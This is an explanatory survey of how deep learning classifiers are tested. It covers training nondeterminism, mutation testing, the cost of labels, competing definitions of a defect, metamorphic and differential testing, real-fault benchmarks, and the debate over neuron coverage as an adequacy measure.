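# Testing deep learning systems: defects, mutants, surprise and uncertainty

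## Trained networks, tests and the cost of labels

Deep learning testing is the part of software engineering that finds wrong outputs in systems built on neural networks and judges whether the search was thorough. Most of its methods come from testing ordinary programs. The field is young. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) collected 144 papers on testing machine learning systems of every kind, and 85% of them had appeared since 2016. Around 120 of the 144 dealt with supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the right answer. The typical system under test is a classifier, which assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes.

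### How a classifier works

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. A common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. For example, suppose a neuron has two incoming connections with weights 0.8 and −0.6. If the incoming numbers are 1 and 0.5, the sum is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the neuron passes on 0.5. If they are 1 and 2, the sum is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the neuron passes on 0. The number passed on is the neuron's activation for that input.

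The last layer yields one raw score per class, v₁ to v_N. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = e^(vᵢ) / (e^(v₁) + … + e^(v_N))

Softmax converts raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier's answer is "cat". These outputs have the form of probabilities, and researchers often treat them as such, but the formula does not guarantee that answers with an output of 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

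A training program sets the network's weights. Developers write this program and collect training data, which consists of inputs labelled with the right class. The program starts from random weights, runs a small batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, usually −ln p, where p is the softmax output for the right class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a horse. The program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these steps many thousands of times, a procedure called gradient descent. Developers therefore influence the weights only indirectly, through the data, the layout of the network and the settings of the training program.

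### Why two trainings of the same code differ

Two networks trained by the same program on the same data will usually differ. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) attributes this to random initial weights, shuffling of the training data, random alterations of the training images, operations such as dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), and low-level computing libraries. The paper also explains that training is unstable, so a tiny change in the initial weights leads to a large change in the final ones.

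Most of this randomness comes from a random number generator, and a developer can fix its starting value, the seed. Results can still vary with a fixed seed, because graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. Computer arithmetic rounds at each step, so the order affects the last digits of the sum. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) measured the effect of this alone by training an image classifier 50 times with the same seed and with different seeds. With the same seed, the standard deviation of test accuracy was still 74% of what it was with different seeds.

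It is less clear how much the differences matter. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep-Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2021) found that training runs with identical data, algorithm and network produced models with different accuracies. The related thesis, *Improving the Reliability of Deep Learning Software Systems*, reports a difference of 10.8% even after excluding weak models. The differences look milder in *Memorization in image classification* (2026), which trained 20 networks from different initial weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. These networks seldom disagreed on either training images or new ones. When trained on random labels instead, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed strongly on new ones.

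Networks with the same accuracy can still behave differently. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), two training runs that differed only in their seed got the same score on a 1,000-item test but disagreed on 17 of the items. Networks that are equally good overall can also get different scores, because they may fail on different inputs and a particular test set may happen to contain more of the inputs on which one of them fails. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) proves that the variance in accuracy between runs, measured on a finite test set, is on average larger than the variance in their true error rates.

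An ordinary program usually gives the same output for the same input each time it is rebuilt, so a tester can treat a changed output as a sign that the code has changed. A retrained network, however, may give a different output only because its initial weights were drawn differently.

### What a test is, and why code coverage fails for networks

A test of an ordinary program consists of an input and the output the program ought to give for it. Whatever supplies the expected output is the oracle. It may be a specification, a second program that does the same job, or the developer's own knowledge. If the actual output differs from the expected one, the tester has found a failure and goes looking for the fault behind it. Consider a function with a single line, which checks whether a customer is an adult:

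`return age >= 18`

A developer might test it with the ages 30 and 10, expecting true and false. Both tests pass, but passing means little if the tests are few or all alike, so testers also want an adequacy criterion, a rule for measuring how thorough a test set is. The best-known criterion is code coverage, the share of a program's lines (or of its branches, the alternative paths at each "if") that run at least once during the tests.

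Coverage is most informative when it is low. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program whose faulty branch runs only when the input is one particular large number. Random tests will almost certainly miss that number, but a coverage report will show that no test ran the branch. Full coverage is much less informative, since the age check reaches it with a single test.

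Code coverage is uninformative for a neural network because practically every input runs all of the network's code, which is a short sequence of multiplications, additions and activation functions. Whether the network classifies an image as a cat or a horse depends on the numbers it computes, so a network with random, untrained weights has the same code coverage as a trained one. Pei and colleagues checked this on 15 networks for tasks ranging from reading handwritten digits to detecting malware. Ten randomly picked inputs gave 100% line coverage on every network, and for most a single input was enough. The same ten inputs drove only between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons above an activation threshold of 0.75. Line coverage is therefore useless for measuring how thoroughly a network has been tested, though whether the share of activated neurons is a good measure is a separate question.

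Developers instead measure accuracy on labelled inputs kept out of training. For a test set of m inputs, accuracy is the number of right answers divided by m. It estimates how often the network will be right on future inputs, provided those resemble the test set. A tester cannot tell from accuracy whether the test set contains the unusual inputs on which the network fails.

### Mutation testing of ordinary programs

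An older idea judges a test set by its ability to notice faults that the tester has planted. The tester takes the program and makes one small change by a fixed rule, the mutation operator. The changed program is a mutant. For the age check, an operator that swaps one comparison for another gives, among others:

`return age > 18`

A test kills a mutant if the mutant and the original give different results on it. Both versions return true for 30 and false for 10, so neither of the two tests above kills the mutant, and it stays live. This shows the developer that a test for age 18 is missing, which code coverage did not reveal. For 18, the original returns true and the mutant returns false.

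The mutation score is the share of mutants that the test set kills. Suppose the tester also makes the mutants `age == 18`, `age < 18` and `age > 17`. The ages 30 and 10 kill the first two. No whole-number age can kill `age > 17`, because that mutant always gives the same answer as the original. It is an equivalent mutant, and the tester should leave it out of the count. The score is then two out of three, and the extra test raises it to three out of three. No general procedure exists for recognising equivalent mutants, so exact scores are hard to obtain for larger programs.

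Killing a mutant requires only comparing its output with the original program's. This takes little effort, but it can miss faults in the original. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) includes a worked example in which one mutant of a small text-conversion program survived a test that should have killed it. The original contained a real fault that made it fail the test in the same way as the mutant. One of the authors had been using the program regularly and believed it was correct. Checking the output against an expected output would have revealed the fault at once.

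Mutation testing relies on two assumptions to connect small planted changes to real faults. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) set them out formally in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. One is the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that programmers write nearly correct code, so either the program P does what its author intended, or some program Q "close" to P does. Suppose P gives the right output on every test, and every close program that behaves differently from P gives a different output on at least one test. Each of those programs then fails a test, so none of them can be the intended one. Under the hypothesis, the intended program must therefore be P or one equivalent to it.

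There are far too many programs close to P to try them all, so testers need a second assumption, the coupling effect, which is that tests that catch simple faults tend to catch complex ones as well. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) had proposed it two years earlier in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. If it holds, the tester needs only the mutants, a small set of programs very close to P. *Fault-Based Testing* offers a reason to believe it. A complex fault consists of several small changes, and a test that detects one of them will also detect the whole fault, unless the other changes mask its effect.

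*A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) reports that several extensive studies confirm the coupling effect, while the evidence on the competent programmer hypothesis is inconclusive. *Teralizer* (2025) cites later work in which mutation scores correlated with the detection of real faults. The competent programmer hypothesis has a more basic problem when applied to networks, since it can apply to the training program but not to the weights, which no programmer wrote.

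### The price of a label

For the age check, anyone can act as the oracle and say whether 18 counts. For a classifier, the oracle is normally a person who looks at the input and writes down the right class. Cameras, logs and web searches supply inputs by the million, and running the network on them is fast. Pei and colleagues needed about 120 milliseconds per image on a single graphics card for one of their larger networks. Labels are scarce, and companies often pay outside firms to produce them. Some labels also require expertise. A security professional can hardly tell whether a program file is malicious without running it in an isolated environment, which is slow.

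Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, illustrate the expense of labelling with ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs in more than 20,000 categories. They say over 49,000 workers took about nine years to label it. ImageNet's makers give the same number of workers but a shorter period. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, date the workers' contribution to 2007–2010. Earlier slides by Li (2010), *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, show zero images in July 2008 and 11 million in April 2010, so most of the labelling took about two years.

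Labelling still took a lot of work. Li's slides estimate the labour for an early plan with 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures per category and three people checking every picture. At two pictures a second, the checking would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years of nonstop work for one person. Crowdsourcing shortened the calendar time by spreading the work over many people. Much of the work was discarding pictures, since in the mammal categories only 26% of the candidates from web searches, on average, showed the right animal.

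Testers can sometimes do without labels. Pei and colleagues found a driving network that steered left on one image of a road and right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of it. The two answers cannot both be right, so a tester can detect the error without a label. They also ran several networks on the same input, treated disagreement as a sign that at least one was wrong, and used a majority vote to decide which. The majority can be wrong, however, and the method misses inputs on which all the networks make the same mistake. Most testing of classifiers therefore still depends on human labels.

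### Three questions

Researchers in the field mostly work on one of three questions. One is whether a given test set is good enough. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary testing with the testing of machine learning, and listed the adequacy criteria for the latter as "unknown". Many candidates now exist. In *ADEPT*, Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) combine several families of them in a single tool, including measures based on neuron activations, distance from the training data and mutants. They built it partly because practitioners had said in interviews that the existing tools were hard to use.

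Another question is which inputs people should label next when a team has many unlabelled inputs and a small budget. Feng and colleagues want likely failures labelled first, so that the work is still useful if the money runs out halfway. The last question is what caused the failures. In the age check, a failing test leads to one line that the developer can correct. In a network, the cause may lie in the training data, in the training program or the library beneath it, or in the learned weights, which can number in the millions.

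## What counts as a defect in a trained network

For a trained network, a failure is one wrong output on one input, and a fault is whatever causes failures. Researchers use "fault", "bug" and "defect" for either one, so defect counts can differ widely. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) describes a small network, LeNet-5, that misread 1,215 of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. If every wrong output is a defect, the network has 1,215 of them. The paper groups similar failures and counts 85 defects. If only developers' mistakes count, the number could be as low as one. Something probably went wrong in training, because a well-trained LeNet-5 misreads only about 1% of these digits.

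### Counting every wrong output

The simplest definition treats each failure as a separate defect. Weiss and Tonella (2022) use this definition in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, which compares methods for deciding which inputs to label first. They write that "each misclassified input would be considered a (unique) fault" and prefer the method that places most of these inputs early.

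Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, define exactly when a test fails. Let O, the oracle, give the correct class O(x) for each input x, and let f(x) be the class to which the network gives its highest output. The test fails if f(x) ≠ O(x). Testers cannot consult the oracle for every input; if they could, there would be no need to train a network.

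This definition requires no theory about causes, and two teams with the same network and the same labels will get the same count. It seems adequate for estimating an error rate or getting the most failures out of a labelling budget, but it works less well as a measure of how much the tests have revealed. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) calls it "highly misleading" to compare selection methods by the number of failures they find, because many inputs may fail for the same reason. Suppose two test sets each contain 100 failures. In the first, all 100 are white lorries in snow that the network classifies as ships, while the second contains 20 different kinds of failure. Developers learn much more from the second set, although the counts are equal.

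Weiss and Tonella add that a wrong output from the network need not cause the whole system to fail. A driving system that analyses many camera frames per second may be able to ignore one misread frame.

### Counting developers' mistakes

Other researchers reserve the word for something a person did wrong. In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) argue that a network's misclassification, unlike an ordinary program's unexpected output, does not necessarily imply a bug, because no network can guarantee complete accuracy. They list eight symptoms that are better grounds for suspicion, most of which appear during training. Examples are mostly inactive neurons, weights that barely change, and a loss that does not fall. Each symptom has typical causes, such as too high or too low a learning rate (the size of the step by which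 training shifts the weights).

*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a fault. The network's behaviour must be inadequate for its task, and the root cause must be a human error made while developing or training it. If a task requires 97% accuracy and a network achieves 99%, its failures on the remaining 1% of inputs are not evidence of a fault under this definition.

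The advantage is that a developer can correct a fault of this sort, but the two conditions are difficult to apply. Few teams write down how much accuracy is adequate, and it is not always clear whether a poor choice was an error. A developer who picks ten layers where five would have done better may have had no way of knowing this in advance.

Researchers also disagree about where to look for defects. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2022) covers only bugs in program code, not those in the data or the underlying libraries. Its terminology also differs, in that a bug becomes a fault when it makes the software operate incorrectly, and the fault leads to a failure when somebody uses the faulty part.

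Paolo Tonella co-wrote both the paper that counts every misclassified input as a defect and the paper that requires a human error. The two definitions suit different studies. The first paper compares ways of ordering inputs, for which labels are enough, while the second examines collections of faults that developers reported and repaired.

### Counting groups of similar failures

A compromise is to group failures that seem to have a common cause and to count the groups. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* does this for image classifiers in four steps:

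1. The tester runs the trained network on both the training set and the test set, and keeps every input that it misclassifies.
2. A separate image network, VGG16, turns each of these images into 512 numbers that describe its content. The tester adds two more numbers, for the correct class and for the class that the network under test gave.
3. An algorithm called UMAP compresses the 514 numbers into a shorter list while trying to keep similar inputs close together. This helps because points in a space of hundreds of dimensions lie too far apart to form clear groups.
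4. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for regions where the points are dense. Each dense region becomes a cluster, and the algorithm sets aside inputs in sparse regions as noise.

Both algorithms have settings that affect the number of clusters. The researchers tried several combinations and kept the one with the best scores. One of these, the silhouette score, compares an input's average distance a to the other members of its cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

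s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 1 and b is 4, the score is 0.75. A score near zero means that the input lies on the border between two clusters. For the six networks in the study, the average scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.75, and the number of clusters from 85 to 187. The researchers discarded the noise, roughly 3% to 9% of the failures in each test set, so those failures do not count towards any fault.

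A good silhouette score shows that the clusters are compact but not what caused the failures, so the researchers ran a further experiment on two networks trained on CIFAR-10. They added 85% of the images in one cluster to the original training set, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%. They repeated this five times for each of the ten largest clusters. The original networks had misclassified every image in the clusters. After retraining, the networks correctly classified an average of 67% and 69% of the held-out images from the same cluster, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. The researchers concluded that failures in one cluster tend to share a fault and that different clusters tend to have different faults.

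The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Images in a cluster look alike and mostly share a correct class, so training on some of them should help with the rest even if the original failures had no common cause. The clusters include training failures, so some held-out images may already have been in the training set. Part of the improvement on other clusters could come from retraining alone, since two trainings of the same network fail on somewhat different inputs. The ten largest clusters are also a small share of the 187 and 177 found for these networks, and the smaller ones might behave differently.

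Another network in the study shows the difference between clusters and causes more directly. It reads house numbers from street photographs, and it misclassified 151 of its 73,257 training images (0.2%) but 3,009 of its 26,032 test images (11.6%). The clustering method reports 147 faults in this network, but a developer would probably diagnose overfitting, meaning that the network had adapted too closely to its training examples, and would try one or two general remedies.

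The original paper calls its method "an approximation", but later work relies on it more heavily. *TEASMA* (2023) assumes that all inputs in a cluster fail because of the same fault. *DeepGD* (2023) treats this as an empirical result, and adds that failures in different clusters come from distinct faults. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues still use the same procedure in 2026, and report 319 faults for a network trained on CIFAR-10, 690 for one trained on CIFAR-100, and 5,801 for one trained on ImageNet. It is safer to read these numbers as counts of different-looking groups of failures.

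The definition of a defect can also change an experiment's result. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* tested whether more varied test sets reveal more defects. When the researchers counted failures, they found no significant correlation. When they counted clusters of failures, their preferred measure of variety showed correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.4 on several networks. This result may be partly circular, because VGG16 supplied the features for both the measure of variety and the clusters. The researchers also checked whether varied test sets simply cover more clusters of every kind. They clustered all the test inputs, including those the network got right, and found no significant positive correlation between the number of these clusters in a test set and the number of failure clusters.

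*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) uses clusters more modestly. Safety engineers look at the images in each cluster and try to work out what they have in common. The result is a failure scenario, a description of the circumstances in which the network may fail. It is useful even if nobody knows which part of the data or the training caused the problem. Finding that part is a separate task called fault localisation.

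### Five hard cases

Suppose half of all readers take a scrawled digit for a 4 and the other half take it for a 9. The formal definition of a failing test assumes that each input has one correct class, and this digit has none. The test set will still give it a single label, perhaps 4, so a network that answers 9 will appear to fail. The developers may have made no mistake, unless the system was supposed to pass such digits to a person. Clustering makes the problem worse because it will probably group this digit with legible 4s that the network did misread. A sensible tester would accept either answer or leave the image out.

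A wrong label in the test set is a fault in the test data that can make a correct answer count as a failure. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", the test records a failure when the network answers "dog". This matters most for accurate networks. If 50 of 10,000 labels are wrong, a perfect network appears to fail 50 times, and for a network with 100 recorded failures, up to half may be spurious.

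Testers often alter images automatically, and the result can be a grey smear that shows nothing recognisable. No class is correct or incorrect for such an image, so the class the network assigns cannot be a failure in the sense of Dunn and colleagues. A tester who copies the label from the original image may record a failure anyway. There could still be a fault if the developers had promised that the system would reject unreadable images.

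Suppose a labelling firm marks all the lorries in the training set as cars, and the network then classifies 500 lorries in the test set as cars. There are 500 defects if we count failures, but only one if we count mistakes. Counting mistakes is more useful to the developers, because correcting the labels and retraining should remove most of the failures together. Clustering should also give one defect, partly because all 500 inputs have the same correct class and the same wrong answer. However, VGG16 may still separate red lorries from white ones, or lorries on motorways from lorries in car parks, so the method could report several faults.

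An open-ended question such as "Name a city in France" has many right answers. The tester can replace the single correct output O(x) with a set of acceptable outputs, and count a failure when the answer lies outside it. This works for cities, but nobody can list all the acceptable summaries of a newspaper article, so someone has to judge each summary against criteria. The clustering method does not carry over directly, because it needs a correct class and a predicted class. The definition based on developers' mistakes carries over best, because behaviour can be inadequate for a task even when there is no single right answer.

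None of the three definitions handles every case, and two of them don't measure what their users say they measure. Counting wrong outputs gives the number of failures, and counting clusters gives a rough estimate of the number of kinds of failure. Only the definition based on developers' mistakes is about faults, and it is the hardest of the three to apply.

### Finding failures without new labels

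All three definitions depend on knowing which outputs are wrong. To reduce labelling, testers look for inputs whose correct output they can infer. They can do this with a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should respond to a change in the input. For image classifiers, the rule is usually that a small change to the image should not change the output.

Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017) applied this to driving networks in *DeepTest*. They took road images with known steering angles and altered them by changing the brightness and contrast, by shifting, rotating or blurring the picture, and by adding artificial fog or rain. A car should steer in much the same way on the altered road. Demanding exactly the same angle would be too strict, as slightly different angles can be equally safe. They therefore compared the network's angle θ′ on the altered image with the recorded angle θ for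 the original, and accepted it if

(θ′ − θ)² ≤ λ × MSE

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images and λ is a number that the tester chooses. If the MSE is 4 and λ is 5, the limit is 20. A deviation of 4 degrees gives 16 and passes, while a deviation of 5 degrees gives 25 and counts as a failure. The method found thousands of failures in three networks from a public driving competition, but the exact number depends on λ.

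Comparing several networks, as Pei and colleagues did in *DeepXplore*, is called differential testing. Their system also searches for inputs on which the networks disagree. It starts with an unlabelled image that all the networks assign to the same class, c. It then picks one network and changes the image step by step so as to increase

(sum of the other networks' outputs for c) − λ × (the chosen network's output for c)

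The search uses gradients as training does, but it changes the pixels instead of the weights. It also tries to activate neurons that earlier tests did not, and it stops when the networks give different predictions. To keep the images realistic, the tester restricts the changes, for example to the overall brightness or to a small rectangle that imitates dirt on the lens.

In both methods, a reported failure is genuine only if the change preserved the correct answer. Dunn and colleagues state this condition formally. The tester needs a way to alter an input x by an amount p, and a limit on p such that every alteration within the limit leaves the correct answer O(x) the same. Most often, testers alter each pixel slightly and cap the size of the alteration. If the cap is low enough to be safe, the altered images all look like the originals, so the tests cannot reveal how the network reacts to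 an object in a different position or of a different shape.

Dunn and colleagues try to avoid this problem with a generator, a network that produces new images of a requested class. They search for small changes to the activations in the first six of the generator's 18 layers that make the classifier give a wrong answer. These layers mainly affect large features such as shape and position. To test the method, they trained classifiers to rely on irrelevant features, for instance to tell castles from palaces by whether the sky was cloudy. Their method detected these planted faults, which the existing methods they tried did not.

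The labels of generated images are less certain. In the team's earlier experiments, human participants judged that around 80% of these images still showed the intended class. If that rate applies to a batch of 1,000 reported failures, about 200 are false alarms. The team considers 80% high enough to reveal faults. That seems reasonable if many failing images point to the same weakness, but 80% would be too low for estimating how often a network fails.

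Simple alterations can also change the right answer, as when a 6 is turned upside down and becomes a 9. Weiss and Tonella built a harder test set of film reviews partly by replacing words with others that begin with the same three letters, to imitate bad autocomplete. This can turn "terrible" into "terrific", and a network that then calls the review positive may well be right.

### The faults that developers report

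The most widely used list of real faults comes from Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*. They read 1,059 documents in which developers discussed or repaired problems: 477 discussions on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and 582 issues, proposed changes and code changes on the code-hosting site GitHub. Only 149 of these concerned faults specific to deep learning. The team then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, which yielded another 226 examples. They sorted the resulting 375 examples into 92 types of fault under five headings:

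- **Training**, the largest group, covers wrong labels, too little data, missing preparation of the data, and unsuitable settings such as a bad learning rate or loss function.
- **Model** covers the design of the network, such as the wrong number of layers or the wrong activation function.
- **Tensors and inputs** covers data of the wrong shape, type or format. A tensor is the array of numbers that one layer passes to the next.
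- **GPU usage** covers mistakes in the use of graphics processors.
- **API** covers wrong or missing calls to the deep learning library.

Problems with training data came up far more often in the interviews than in the online documents. Too little training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never online, and wrong training labels came up 12 times in the interviews and once online. Tensors of the wrong shape showed the opposite pattern, coming up five times in the interviews and 21 times online. This is probably because developers can get help with crashing code by posting it on a forum, but people on a forum can't easily fix a poor dataset. Research based only on online sources will therefore tend to miss faults in training data.

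Training data faults also seem to be the most troublesome. In a follow-up survey of 21 other developers, 95% had encountered problems with training data. Of those, 61% called the problems critical and 78% said they took a lot of effort to fix. Only 24% had encountered missing, redundant or wrong layers, and none of them called the problem critical.

Many faults on the list never lead to a wrong classification. For example, a tensor of the wrong shape usually crashes the program, so there may be no trained network to test. Methods that look for wrong outputs target faults that let the network run but make it perform worse than it should.

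### How hard it is to reproduce real faults

Researchers who want to know whether a testing method finds real faults need a collection of faults they can reproduce. To build one, Morovati and colleagues checked 1,777 bugs from GitHub and 1,296 posts from Stack Overflow. They reproduced 62 bugs from GitHub (3.48%) and 38 from Stack Overflow (2.93%), though the paper's introduction gives 5.3% and 3.34%. The main obstacles were missing data and missing information about library versions. The percentages somewhat understate how many bugs are reproducible, because the team also discarded bugs that were unrelated to machine learning or used an old version of Python.

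Jahangirova and colleagues examined five published collections, including this one, and found 305 of the 490 faults suitable for their analysis. They called a fault realistic if the faulty code, the repair and the training data all matched the original report, and if the data could plausibly occur in practice. Only 47 of the 305 faults (15.4%) met all of these conditions. In one case, a developer had posted a question asking why a network that predicted toxicity never gave negative values. The collection's creators did not have the dataset, so they took the list of expected outputs from the post, arranged it in eight columns and trained the network on that. In another case, the accepted repair corrected a single typing error and raised accuracy from 10% to 95%, but the "repaired" version in the collection also had different activation functions and a different batch size.

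The team then tried to reproduce 90 faults rather than 47, because they dropped the conditions on training data for one collection devoted to tensor shapes, where the data hardly matter. They reproduced 49, or 54%. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) gives the figure as 52%, citing a 2024 version of the study. Twenty-nine of the 49 came from the collection on tensor shapes, so the number of reproducible faults that affect a network's accuracy is smaller still.

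Morovati and colleagues described all 100 faults in their collection as completely reproducible. Jahangirova and colleagues excluded 32 of them, seven because the faulty and repaired programs did not really differ. They judged 29 of the rest realistic and reproduced 12 of those. For nine of the other 17, they trained the faulty and repaired versions 20 times each and found no statistically significant difference in performance. The original developers may have retrained once, seen an improvement caused by a different random start, and credited it to the repair.

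## Neuron coverage as a measure of test quality

Neuron coverage is the oldest adequacy criterion designed for neural networks. Pei and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as a replacement for line coverage. They defined it as the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one input in the test set T:

NC(T, t) = (neurons with an activation above t for some input in T) / (all neurons in the network)

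A tester can compute neuron coverage without labels, using only the activations from one run of the network on each input. If neuron coverage measured test quality well, a team could tell how thorough a test set was before paying to label it.

### Five measures on four neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and a test set of two inputs produces these activations:

| Neuron | Input 1 | Input 2 |
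|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.6 | 1.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, input 1 activates A and D, and input 2 activates B and D. C stays below the threshold both times, so neuron coverage is 3/4, or 75%. With a threshold of 0.85, only A and D count as activated, and coverage falls to 50%.

Neuron coverage treats activations of 0.6 and 1.3 the same. *DeepGauge* (Ma et al., 2018) proposed finer measures, most of which compare each activation with the neuron's range on the training data. Suppose that range was 0 to 1 for all four neurons.

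- k-multisection coverage divides each range into k equal sections and gives the share of sections that at least one activation falls into. With k = 4 there are 16 sections. A and B cover two each, and C and D cover one each, so coverage is 6/16, or 37.5%.
- Boundary coverage counts only activations outside the ranges. Each neuron has one region below its minimum and one above its maximum, which makes eight regions. Only D's activation of 1.3 falls in one of them, so coverage is 12.5%.
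- Strong activation coverage uses the upper regions alone, so it is 1/4, or 25%.
- Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one input. With k = 1, A ranks first on input 1 and D on input 2, so coverage is 50%.

Some of these targets may be impossible to reach. If the neurons use ReLU, no activation can fall below zero, so boundary coverage in this layer cannot exceed 50%.

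### The argument for coverage

The case for these measures has two premises: a test set with more varied activations makes the network behave in more varied ways, and more varied behaviour exposes more faults. If both hold, a tester should prefer the test set with higher coverage and keep adding inputs until coverage stops rising.

The argument is appealing because of an analogy with ordinary programs, where a faulty line cannot cause a failure unless it runs. But Yuan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that a neuron below the threshold can still affect the prediction. In the example above, A counts as inactive on input 2 but still passes 0.4 to the next layer. Yuan and colleagues also note that the outputs of neurons in a layer often rise and fall together, so a tester cannot treat the neurons as independent units to cover one at a time.

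### Does varied activation mean varied behaviour?

Neuron coverage cannot distinguish varied test sets from monotonous ones if nearly every test set maximises it. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% coverage. But Pei and colleagues found that all 10,000 MNIST test images reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks. The choice of network and threshold can easily produce such differences. When Ren, Song and colleagues measured coverage on several older language models in *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), 5,000 texts gave 100% coverage on BERT with a threshold of 0.25 but 83% with 0.75.

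Boundary coverage is harder to saturate, but its values vary just as widely. In *DeepHunter* (2018), the starting images reached 0.1% on one image classifier, while Ren and colleagues' unaltered texts reached 45% to 50%. A target such as "80% coverage" therefore means different things for different networks.

With top-k coverage, every input puts exactly k neurons per layer into the top k, so every single input has the same coverage, 25% in the example with k = 1. A tester therefore cannot use the score to tell a strange input from an ordinary one. The score for a whole test set also stops rising early. Feng and colleagues reported in *DeepGini* that about 1% of a test set can be enough to reach the maximum.

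Other evidence supports this premise. Ren and colleagues compared a set of varied texts with sets made by adding small errors, such as misspellings, to copies of a few texts. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in about four out of five combinations of measure and model. They also found that 5,000 texts from two classes nearly always had higher coverage than 5,000 from one class. This suggests that coverage can detect a badly lopsided test set, but a tester can detect missing classes more easily by counting the network's predictions for each class.

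The experiment with copied texts depends on the assumption that noisy copies add little variety. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute this assumption for images. They took 100 random images from CIFAR-10, filled a test set with noisy copies of them, and compared its distribution of activations with that of the full test set. The difference (a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions) was 0.00006. It was about 200 times as large when the 100 images came from a single cluster of similar activations. So a set that looks repetitive to a person can still produce nearly the full variety of activations. This undermines the ranking that Ren and colleagues expected, but it also counts against the premise, because the network can produce varied activations from essentially the same 100 pictures.

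### Does varied behaviour expose more faults?

Kim and colleagues argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties. A test set of only unusual inputs may cause many failures and still have low coverage, because it leaves out the ordinary cases. Similarly, in conventional programs, one failing test usually covers less code than a large set of passing ones.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) added a term that rewards higher neuron coverage to a standard method for creating adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), this made the method worse at producing failures. Kim and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that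 pursuing coverage can make inputs less natural. The study is a good reason not to use coverage as a goal when generating inputs. It is weaker evidence about coverage as a measure of existing test sets, since a search with two goals will often do worse on each.

Yang and colleagues repeated and extended a 2020 experiment by Yan and colleagues, using four image collections. They altered training images with DeepHunter, a tool that makes changes such as rotating, blurring and brightening. They selected altered images that the network misclassified and that raised coverage, added them to the training data in several steps, and retrained the network. Coverage rose with each step, but none of their measures of the network's quality improved steadily. They also compared networks retrained on misclassified images that raised coverage with networks retrained on misclassified images that did not.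 None of the differences on eleven quality measures was statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487). Some of these values are low enough that a larger experiment might find a small benefit, but there is no sign of a large one.

One of their results is more favourable to coverage-guided tools. Gradient-based methods for creating adversarial examples found significantly more failures than DeepHunter, but retraining on those examples did not repair the failures DeepHunter had found, and accuracy on DeepHunter's images fell. The tool apparently finds a different kind of failure. It is unclear how much of this is due to coverage and how much to the way the tool alters images.

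Larger test sets tend to have both higher coverage and more failures, so a fair comparison should hold size constant. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Yan and colleagues that used test sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage, which is based on distance from the training data, correlated positively with the share of failures, but measures based on neuron outputs did not.

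Other studies give similar results:

- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* compared neuron coverage and four of its refinements with the number of failure clusters in a test set, and concluded that coverage is a poor indicator of faults.
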